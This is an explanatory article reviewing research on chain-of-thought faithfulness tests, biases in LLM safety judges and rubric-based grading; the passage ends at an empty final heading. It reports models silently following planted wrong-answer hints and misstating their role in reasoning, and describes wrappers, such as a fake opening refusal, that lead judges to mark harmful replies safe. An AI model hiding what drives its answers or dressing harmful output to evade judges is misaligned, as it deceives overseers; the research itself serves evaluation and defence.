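Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read these steps for signs of bad behaviour, but this works only if they show what influenced the model. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning states that the model used it.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three detectors on the same reasoning texts. Twelve models with public weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. There were five types of hint:

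- **Sycophancy:** a Stanford professor believes that this is the answer.
- **Consistency:** the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation.
- **Metadata:** tags attached to the question contain this answer.
- **Grader:** the automatic grading system expects this answer.
- **Unethical:** the answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key.

A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. The first detector used 38 regular expressions to search the reasoning for text such as mentions of a professor's opinion. The second used the same patterns and sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. The third was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every case on its own. The table shows the share of cases in which each detector found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

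| Hint | Cases | Patterns | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 650 | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Overall, as reported | 10,276 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The overall rates differ by up to 13 points, but the gap for sycophancy is 43 points. On the sycophancy cases, the panel method and Sonnet had a kappa of only 0.06. In 883 cases only the panel method found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did.

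The choice of detector also changed which models looked most open about their reasoning:

| Model | Patterns | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rank with panel | Rank with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 | 1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 | 3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 10 | 9 |
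| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 | 12 |

The correlation between the two rankings of all 12 models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. This is a rough estimate because there are so few models (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). The companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), states that the relative rankings are stable across both methods. This is true of the last two places, but hardly of the model that falls from first to seventh.

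### Missed paraphrases

Fixed patterns may cause some of the differences by missing acknowledgements phrased in other words. The panel read only the cases without a match, so the gap between the first two detectors should show how many acknowledgements the patterns missed. The panel raised the reported overall rate from 74.4% to 82.6%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points.

However, the study's figures for the first rate are inconsistent. Averaging the pattern rates across the five hint types, weighted by number of cases, gives 81.9%, not 74.4%. Doing the same across the 12 models gives 74.5%. Both averages cover the same 10,276 cases, so they should be equal. If the rates by hint type are right, the panel added only 0.7 points, or about 70 cases instead of about 840. The published tables don't show which version is correct.

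Even with the right figure, this gap would be an imperfect measure of missed paraphrases. According to *Lie to Me*, the panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each reasoning text. That is about 1,000 English tokens, and most models' median text was longer, so the panel could not see acknowledgements that came after that point. Sonnet found an acknowledgement in another 722 cases (7.0%) where neither the patterns nor the panel had found one.

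Sonnet's classification may be too generous to the model in some of those 722 cases. In one of Young's examples, the model writes in its reasoning that an answer seems most consistent with "the expected format". Sonnet counted this as a reference to the answer in the metadata, but the phrase could also refer to the layout of the question.

A looser list can also change the result considerably. In a side analysis, *Lie to Me* searched for single keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized" and found them in 59.5% of Seed-1.6-Flash's reasoning texts, compared with 26.5% for the stricter patterns. The stricter patterns probably missed real acknowledgements, but a single keyword can also match a text in which the model doesn't acknowledge the hint's influence. Without human labels, there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from missed acknowledgements and how much from false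 matches.

### Mention and dependence

The sycophancy gap has a different main cause, because the patterns alone already reach 96.8% there and so can miss few cases. The patterns check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, whereas Sonnet was prompted to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer.

A model might write that the professor suggested B, analyse the problem and conclude that B is correct. The first two detectors count this as an acknowledgement because the pattern matches. Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental and the analysis as the reason for the answer. Both verdicts are reasonable, since they rest on different criteria.

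The panel answered the same question about dependence as Sonnet, but only for cases without a pattern match. The second detector therefore counts a bare mention if it uses a listed phrase, but requires dependence otherwise. This is why adding language models to the patterns moved the overall rate further from Sonnet's.

An answer can also depend on the hint even when the reasoning doesn't say so. In every case in the study, the model switched to the hinted wrong answer, so the hint probably did affect most of them. Reasoning that mentions the hint but presents the answer as the result of independent analysis therefore probably misstates the hint's role. Sonnet's stricter question can detect this, but a pattern can't.

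Some switches may have happened by chance, though. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so did not measure how often answers change anyway. When an answer changes by chance, the model has no influence from the hint to report, but the switch still lowers the measured rate. This matters most for weak hints, because chance changes make up a larger share of their switches. The consistency hint produced the fewest switches and also has Sonnet's lowest rate, which chance may partly explain.

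The question about mention is easy enough to validate. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether a response mentioned a misleading cue. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 cases (kappa 0.94). In all three disagreements, the judge marked a mention where the annotator marked silence. The judge therefore missed 3 of the 14 silent responses in cases where the cue was false evidence, so high overall agreement can hide weak detection of the cases that matter most. Young had no human labels for either question and therefore doesn't claim that any of the three detectors is correct.

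### Monitors that read reasoning

What a monitor should check for depends on how people use its warnings. If a person will review each flagged case, checking for a mention of the hint is often enough, because a mention shows the reviewer that something in the prompt may have influenced the answer. On Young's sycophancy cases, a monitor that flags mentions would have caught about 97%, and one that requires the text to give the hint as a reason would have caught 54%. If people instead rely on the reasoning to explain the decision, a mention is too weak, since the text can name the hint and still misrepresent its role.

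These percentages measure only the monitor's recall, because Young classified only the cases where the model followed the hint. Models may also mention a professor's opinion and then reject it, and flagging those mentions would be a false alarm for a monitor meant to catch undue influence. To measure precision, a researcher would have to run the same detector on the cases where the hint had no effect, which serve the same purpose as harmless control prompts in a refusal test.

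Detection also depends on which text the monitor reads. In *Lie to Me*, the keyword lists found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Final answers are usually much shorter and keywords are a crude measure, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the gap appears in all 12 models, and a monitor that reads only final answers would probably miss most of these references.

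A pattern-based monitor can also appear to work better on some models than on others because the models write differently. If the rates by model are right, the panel added 30 points for Nemotron-Nano-9B and only 1.4 for Qwen3.5-27B. Someone who tested the patterns on Qwen would conclude that they miss almost nothing, and would then miss many of Nemotron's acknowledgements. The patterns therefore need checking against human labels for every model, and again after training that changes a model's style. A judge doesn't depend on fixed phrases, but safety judges can also be sensitive to style.

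### Comparing published rates

Published rates of acknowledgement are hard to compare for the same reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. In Young's data, the rate for the same model is 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the patterns and panel. The 20-point difference between the last two rates comes entirely from the detector, because the texts are identical.

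The detector is only one possible reason for the other 36 points. Chen and colleagues also used a Sonnet-based classifier, but with a different prompt, and Young's hints were more explicit and so probably easier to acknowledge. The version of DeepSeek-R1 may have changed as well. The three numbers are therefore not enough to conclude that the model became more open about its reasoning.

Comparisons within one study are safer because every model gets the same hints and the same detector. Even then, Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B reversed order when the detector changed, so a claim that one model's reasoning is more trustworthy also needs to hold across several detectors. This is a reason to report a range instead of a single rate.

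## Do LLM judges and written rubrics remove the wording bias from safety evaluations?

LLM judges and written rubrics reduce the wording bias in safety evaluations but don't remove it. In a test of eight judges, changes of style didn't affect most of them, but when a polite refusal was added to the start of harmful replies that GPT-4o-mini had caught, it labelled a fifth of them safe. A shorter grading prompt prevented most of these errors. Rubrics can also bring the bias back, because good answers fail a criterion that requires the details of one expert's answer, much as they fail exact match.

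### Rewriting replies in another style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety judges respond to content or style by changing only the style. The study used a language model to rewrite 100 human-labelled replies, half harmful and half safe, as bullet points, as news and as a story. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so a judge that relies on meaning should make about the same errors on every version. The table shows the share of harmful replies that four safety judges missed.

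| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The story style increased the share of harmful replies that judges missed by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. The size of WildGuard's increase is uncertain because it amounts to only five of the 50 harmful replies. These three judges also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, so the style made them more lenient in general. LLaMA Guard 3 became slightly stricter and raised more false alarms.

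A rewrite can also change the content, though. A story may omit a step that the original spelled out, and a person might still call the story harmful while a judge with a stricter threshold doesn't.

### Adding a sentence to an unchanged reply

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by leaving the reply unchanged. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public jailbreak benchmark and put one of nine fixed texts, which they call wrappers, before or after each. Six wrappers make a harmful reply sound safe, and three make a refusal sound dangerous. A wrapped harmful reply still contains the harmful content word for word, so a judge that stops calling it unsafe has made an error.

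The eight judges were a list of refusal phrases, GPT-4o-mini with two grading prompts, three other chat models and two safety classifiers that companies use as filters. The table shows how many of the harmful replies a judge had caught were labelled "safe" when the wrapper was added. The last row shows how often the judge's verdict changed on identical input.

| Wrapper | GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
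|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then "hypothetically" | 19.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| "For a university course" | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Reflection on ethics | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Closing moral warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disagreement with itself | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Most judges' verdicts barely changed, and the weaknesses varied by judge. The refusal that misled GPT-4o-mini had less than half the effect on Llama Guard 4, and the course sentence that misled Llama Guard 4 hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. Asking the judge again doesn't help much. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's figure fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

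Wrappers could also make a judge stricter. Llama Guard 4 had missed 23 of the 300 harmful replies, but it caught 16 of those when the closing moral warning was added. This is an improvement, but the verdicts still changed because of a sentence unrelated to the harm.

The two largest effects come from wrappers that add a claim, such as that the text is for a course, which arguably changes more than style. Wrappers that add only commentary changed 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. These rates are small but several times the models' normal inconsistency.

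Real models sometimes give an answer inside an apparent refusal, so even the refusal wrapper is plausible. GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt caught 97% of the plain harmful replies and 78% of those with the wrapper. Suppose two models each give harmful help on 20% of requests, but the second always opens with the refusal. If the judge raises no false alarms, it would report harmful rates of 19.4% for the first model and 15.7% for the second, although both give harmful help equally often. The effect also depended on which model wrote the reply. The refusal hid 39% of the harmful replies from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, but only 8% of those from GPT-4.

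The choice of judge mattered even without wrappers. All eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the replies, and different judges picked different models as the safest. Zhou and colleagues don't attribute changes in the models' safety ranking to the wrappers, because the four models' scores were so close that the order was already unstable.

Two annotators checked a sample of 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content.

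The chat models in this test are all small or mid-sized, and the judges in *Know Thy Judge* date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may be much harder to mislead, but neither study tested comparable models.

### Choosing the safer of two replies

An apology can have a much larger effect in evaluations that ask the judge which of two replies is safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges in two ways. In the first test, the judge compared a reply with a copy of itself that began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. In the second, it compared replies from two different models, with an apology added to all of one model's replies. The first column shows the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the apology minus the share in which it preferred the plain version. The second shows how much the apology changed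 the model's win rate.

| Judge | Same reply, with and without apology | Replies from two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 points |
| Llama 3 70B | +66% | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | +39% | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 98%, comes from the first test, which measures how consistently a judge prefers the apology, not how strongly. If two replies are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide every pair. When the replies also differ in other ways, the apology decides only the close cases, so the 15 points are a better estimate of the effect in a real comparison. That is still enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

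In the second test, a reply's position mattered more than its wording and moved win rates by up to 29 points. An evaluator can cancel most of the position effect by running every comparison in both orders, but there is no equivalent method for cancelling the effect of an apology. Lengthening a reply without changing its meaning moved win rates by no more than about 2 points.

Larger judges weren't consistently more robust, and close agreement with human labels didn't guarantee robustness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe replies in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people on most of them by recognising apologies. Panels of judges agreed better with people and were more robust than single judges, but even the best panels remained sensitive to added text.

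### When the definition of safety changes

A judge that ignores style can still apply the wrong standard. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the verdicts of 13 judges followed new definitions of safety. One definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral mentions of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm.

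On 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Leaving the original definition out of the prompt hardly affected their accuracy. The judges apparently relied on the idea of safety from their training, which happened to match the original definition.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, and removed every mention of safety. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. So they could apply the new definitions, but the word "unsafe" seems to have made them use the old one instead.

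This matters to anyone whose policy differs from those of the large AI companies. A tool for journalists, for instance, may need to describe violence or drug use. A standard judge could mark such descriptions as unsafe even if the policy in its prompt allows them, and tests that use an ordinary policy wouldn't reveal the error.

LLM judges applied new facts more readily than new rules. On 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. Explaining an unrelated term did no noticeable harm. Adding a short glossary to the prompt can therefore reduce errors caused by new vocabulary.

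### How a rubric works

A rubric replaces the single question "is this safe?" with several narrower ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, an analytic one scores each aspect, such as accuracy or tone, and an atomic one consists of yes-or-no statements. Yes-or-no statements are easier to mark consistently. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded school science answers, and its agreement with the human labels fell from a kappa of 0.51 with two possible marks to 0.34 with five.

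Scoring with an atomic rubric takes three steps:

1. An expert or a language model writes the criteria for a task and gives each one a weight. Criteria for serious mistakes can have negative weights.
2. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. A program adds the weights of the criteria that are met and divides by the sum of the positive weights.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, write this as

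score = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Their own rubrics use weights of 5 for critical, 3 for major and 1 for minor criteria.

Suppose a parent writes that their son has swallowed bleach. An invented rubric for the reply could be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to contact a poison centre or emergency service immediately | 5 |
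| Warns against making the child vomit | 3 |
| Tells the parent to keep the bottle to show to medical staff | 1 |
| Advises giving vinegar to neutralise the bleach | −5 |

A reply that meets the first three criteria and avoids the fourth scores 9/9 = 1. If it also recommends vinegar, it still scores 4/9 = 0.44, even though following it could injure the child. Adding up the weights lets good advice offset dangerous advice, so a safety evaluation may need to fail any reply that contains a serious error.

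### Criteria that bring exact match back

A rubric removes the wording bias only if its criteria describe what a reply has to achieve. Suppose the author of the bleach rubric had copied the first criterion from an American expert's answer: "Tells the parent to call Poison Control on 1-800-222-1222." The two versions give different marks:

| Reply | Good advice? | Copied criterion | Criterion by meaning |
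|---|---|---|---|
| Call Poison Control now on 1-800-222-1222. | yes | met | met |
| Call your local emergency number or poison centre now. | yes | not met | met |
| If he feels ill tomorrow, call Poison Control on 1-800-222-1222. | no | met | not met |

The copied criterion rejects a valid reply and accepts a dangerous one. If the second reply also contains the other two pieces of advice, the copied criterion lowers its score from 1 to 0.44, the same score as the reply that recommends vinegar. An LLM judge doesn't prevent this, because a judge that follows the criterion gives the same marks.

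Tkachenko and colleagues ran into this problem while developing Rubricon, a program that generates rubrics. In one experiment, a language model compared a reply with an expert's answer and listed its flaws, and a second call turned those flaws into new criteria. The criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, so they risked penalising other correct answers. The paper reports this as an observation and doesn't count how many good answers would fail such criteria.

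A criterion can also be too strict because it combines several requirements. One of Rubricon's test questions is about a friend with severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. The first draft of the rubric required any reply that discusses an adrenaline injector to state that it goes into the outer thigh and works through clothing. A reply by Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the outer thigh but didn't mention clothing. If the criterion is read strictly, the reply gets no credit for naming the thigh, which is the more important requirement. Rubricon's guidelines call for one requirement per criterion, which would split this one in two.

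The guidelines also require criteria that make sense on their own, because Rubricon's grader is given the reply and one criterion but not the user's question. A criterion such as "gives the right emergency number" would fail, because the right number depends on where the user lives and the grader doesn't have that information.

German examination law forbids examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it differs from the model answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviewed research on automatic grading of legal answers and found that task-specific rubrics did the most to bring LLM judges closer to human graders. However, no study in the review had tested a grader on defensible alternative solutions. High agreement could therefore come from answers that resemble the model answer, where a rubric copied from that answer would cause the fewest grading errors.

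### HealthBench

The best-known large rubric benchmark with safety content is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark. GPT-4.1 marks answers against the criteria, and the developers afterwards compared its marks with physicians'.

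A low HealthBench score doesn't necessarily mean that a reply is dangerous. Tkachenko and colleagues show two replies to the peanut question that scored 0.21 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.34 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) under the physicians' rubric. Both tell the user to call emergency services, use an adrenaline injector if there is one and not rely on over-the-counter medicine. The rubric points they missed may concern useful details, but reading 0.21 as the probability that the Gemini reply is safe would badly misjudge that reply.

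HealthBench's example answers by physicians also scored poorly on the benchmark's own criteria, so Tkachenko and colleagues decided not to treat them as model answers. The scores may be low because the criteria list everything a thorough reply might contain, whereas a doctor answering a worried person picks out a few points.

Rubrics can reverse the length bias of token F1. If most criteria have positive weights, each additional piece of advice can earn points, and padding loses none unless a criterion penalises it. For this reason, *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 cases from clinicians' own conversations with AI. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten, so meeting only a handful of easy ones earns nothing.

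Another variant, HealthBench Consensus, is limited to 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. Physicians often disagree when grading. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites an emergency medicine study in which physicians gave exactly the same score for a final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time, and argues that clinical graders should be measured against that level of agreement rather than perfection. This much disagreement also suggests that a criterion written by a single physician may just reflect that physician's preferences.

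### Evidence for and against rubrics

The strongest evidence for rubrics comes from exams. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model configurations answer 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade each other's answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained only 0.2%. Six costlier judges gave nearly the same scores. One model family's answers were more than twice as long as the other's but did not earn higher marks.

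However, "rubric" here includes the official answer. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable and 0 if a score depends only on who graded. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. With neither the official answer nor the rest of the rubric, it fell to 0.628, and average scores rose by 7 points out of 100. The official answer therefore accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect on agreement, as a reference answer does for judges of factual correctness.

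Safety evaluations usually have no official answer, since there are many good ways to refuse a request or support someone in distress, and the exam results are weakest for questions of this kind. In the same study, the judges gave all six essays on a topic almost the same mark, with or without criteria. No human graded the answers, so the judges' agreement with each other doesn't show that their marks were right.

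Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate than no criteria at all. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better (JudgeBench) or people preferred one (PPE). The table shows how often the judge picked the better or preferred answer.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
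|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Generated from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Generated with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Generated, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Criteria that a model wrote from the question alone lowered the judge's accuracy in all four cases. Showing the model some sample answers first helped, but the resulting criteria beat a judge without criteria in only one case. On JudgeBench, criteria written from the question alone did worse than chance, perhaps partly because of ties. Both answers often meet general criteria and get the same score, and the judge prefers an answer only if its score is higher.

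The refined version splits criteria that too many sample answers meet and removes criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Removing the latter makes sense only if the strong model's answers are better. That might not be true in a safety test, because a strong model that complies with a dangerous request may give more harmful help than a weak one.

Shen and colleagues' findings don't contradict Lin's, because Lin took the criteria from published exam material, while Shen and colleagues needed a model to invent theirs. Rubricon uses a more elaborate process but still only partly reproduces experts' judgments. When its rubrics and the physicians' rubrics were used to rank eight models' replies to the same HealthBench questions, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.39.

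Adding sensible criteria doesn't always help either. For the peanut question, Rubricon's first draft correlated at 0.61 with the physicians' ranking. Adding four criteria, including one against guaranteeing a recovery, lowered the correlation to 0.42. Removing criteria that a weak or evasive reply could easily meet then raised it to 0.93. These figures are rough because there were only eight replies, but they show how much a score can depend on the choice of criteria, even when each one looks reasonable.

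### Agreement with people on safety criteria

The most direct evidence on safety rubrics comes from DiagSafe, a benchmark by Tencent. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of 3,489 prompts, based on a written policy for that type of harm. The rubrics average 4.5 safety criteria, each naming a concrete harm and listing exemptions, such as general explanations or legal information. A reply counts as unsafe if it meets at least one criterion and no exemption applies, so good advice can't offset harm. Usefulness gets a separate score.

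People labelled 236 replies, and the same judge graded them with three kinds of instructions:

| Instructions | Agreement with people | Errors in 236 replies |
|---|---|---|
| General safety prompt | 87.29% | 30 |
| Policy for the type of harm | 86.86% | 31 |
| Rubric for the specific prompt | 95.34% | 11 |

The policy alone was no better than the general prompt, which fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that definitions have little effect on judges' verdicts. The specific criteria removed almost two thirds of the errors, probably because a question such as "does the reply explain how to make this?" leaves less room for interpreting what counts as safe. The rubrics also gave the best results with two other judges, so the advantage isn't limited to the model that wrote them.

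These figures show that specific criteria improve agreement on ordinary replies, but not that they stop style from misleading a judge. The evidence for that is much more limited and comes mainly from two prompts that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini. The general prompt already warned that a reply can begin with a refusal and still be harmful. The shorter prompt, which told the judge to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, cut errors from 19.9% to 1.7%. This large effect was measured with only one model and one set of replies.

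A rubric must also specify whether a warning counts as style or content. In one DiagSafe example, a user asks for a warm and funny description of inhaling gas from cream canisters. A reply that described the sensation but stressed nerve damage was safe, while one that described the pleasure with too little warning was unsafe. A warning can help make a description that might tempt someone safe, but it makes no difference to step-by-step instructions, because the steps work just as well with it.

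Other safety judges show how much agreement varies with the task:

- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests assistants that see through a wearer's camera, and compares GPT-4.1 with the majority of three people on 225 replies.
- *IndicSafeEval* (2026) covers jailbreaks in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with 100 replies per language.
- *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests whether replies by an AI counsellor are harmful, and compares the judge with two experts on about 90 replies.
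- *FUSE* (2026) covers dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and compares the judge with three experts.

| Study | What the judge decided | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety for Whom?* | unsafe or not, judged by refusal | 93.8% | – |
| *Safety for Whom?* | aspects of understanding the danger | 80.0–96.4% | – |
| *IndicSafeEval* | safe or unsafe | – | 0.81–0.84 |
| *MHSafeEval* | harmful or not | 77.9–86.8% | 0.33–0.39 |
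| *FUSE* | verdict on a model's defences | – | 0.52 |

*MHSafeEval* describes its judge as strongly aligned with the experts, but the kappa is low. The ranges for raw agreement and kappa imply that the judge and the experts would have agreed on 64% to 80% of the replies by chance, probably because most replies were harmful. If so, a judge that called every reply harmful would also have agreed with the experts most of the time.

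Agreement also varies between criteria within a study. In *Safety for Whom?*, agreement differed by 16 points between the best and worst aspects of understanding, so an average would not show how low the worst one was. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges with each other on six safety criteria and found them less reliable on the more subjective ones. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

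Outside safety, Tkachenko and colleagues compared LLM graders with experts on more than 3,400 marks for professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics. GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.58, and three larger models did no better. When GPT-5 mini graded the same replies eight times, its marks agreed on 97.2% of criteria. Most of its disagreement with the experts was therefore consistent across runs, so averaging them would not remove it.

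In *FUSE*, the three experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, while the judge reached 0.52 on the same verdicts, so the judge was clearly less reliable than another expert would have been. It understated the danger most in the transcripts that the experts considered most unsafe. In a separate task, rating how harmful a reply's content was, it came closest to the experts on the most harmful replies.

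## How can a biased score be checked and corrected?

Researchers can check a scorer without human grading by giving it answers whose correct marks they already know. But correcting a model's score requires hand-graded answers, usually a separate sample for each model, because a scorer may reject one model's correct answers far more often than another's. Applying a correction measured on one model to another can make a comparison worse than no correction.

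### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The easiest test uses the reference answers. A program rewrites each one in a way that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop, and submits the result to the scorer as if a model had written it. Any rejection is therefore false. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) calls these rewrites certified equivalents and uses them to test four rule-based scorers on 4,990 reference answers from mathematics.

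| Scorer | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of string, number and symbolic checks | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation (74%) |

Math-Verify, the tolerant program that Hugging Face adopted for its leaderboard, rejected ½ in both settings when a full stop followed it. Faults like this are easy to fix once found. The cascade never rejected a rewrite, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of them, and those failures need a different fix.

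Xin describes the inputs as identical, but each scorer's percentage covers only the kinds of rewrite that scorer is meant to handle. The string normaliser rejected all the sets and unreduced fractions, but its percentage leaves them out. If every rewrite is counted for every scorer, the published figures imply that the normaliser accepted about 87% and the plain-expression setting about 42%.

The audit is better at finding a scorer's faults than at measuring how much they matter, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of real correct answers that a scorer wrongly rejects. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics tests, for example, Math-Verify accepted over 90% of the real correct answers on average.

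### Changes that alter the meaning

A scorer that accepts every answer would get a perfect score on the first test, so scorers also need a test with answers that are certainly wrong. Xin created such answers by changing whole-number references by one. Three of the scorers rejected them all. The cascade rejected all those with references below 10,000 and accepted all those with references of 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000.

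The cascade's overall false acceptance rate on this test was 16%, but that rate depends only on how many of the references were large numbers. The fault would never appear on a benchmark with small numbers, but it could affect most near misses on one about populations.

### From mathematics to prose

Both tests also work well for short factual answers. If the reference is "Paris", a program can submit the correct answer "The answer is Paris" and the wrong answer "not Paris". It can also reorder a date or swap in the reference from another question.

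Longer prose is harder because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied rewrite tests to models rather than scorers. Of 967 apparent failures checked by hand, 62% were real, and faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that deciding whether a model's two outputs mean the same thing requires another imperfect scorer. Tests of a right-or-wrong scorer avoid this problem because they only need to check whether two marks are equal.

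The expected result also depends on what the scorer measures. Extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) used a language model to design tests for five prose scorers, including scorers for toxicity and faithfulness to a source. Of 133 proposed tests, 108 suited the scorer's purpose, and 77 of those remained valid after a check of the generated texts. Without validation, more than 40% of the proposed tests would have been unreliable.

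GPT-5.2 did that validation, so its own mistakes may remain. But there is some outside evidence for the faithfulness tests. Ranking 11 judge models by the share of these tests they passed gave nearly the same order as a benchmark with human labels (rank correlation 0.85).

People can review the generated texts used to test a judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges by changing the format, wording and length of texts, and by rewriting them in ways that should reverse the verdict. The generated versions of essays and short replies needed no human edits. When a model edited agent transcripts to add a violation, reviewers had to correct 14 of 16. Claude Opus 4.5 then missed 5 of the 16 planted violations, and the other three judges missed 2 each.

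Running eight tests on ten samples took 80 model calls. With ten samples, one changed verdict moves a result by ten percentage points, so a test this small can reveal only large faults.

### Correcting for known error rates

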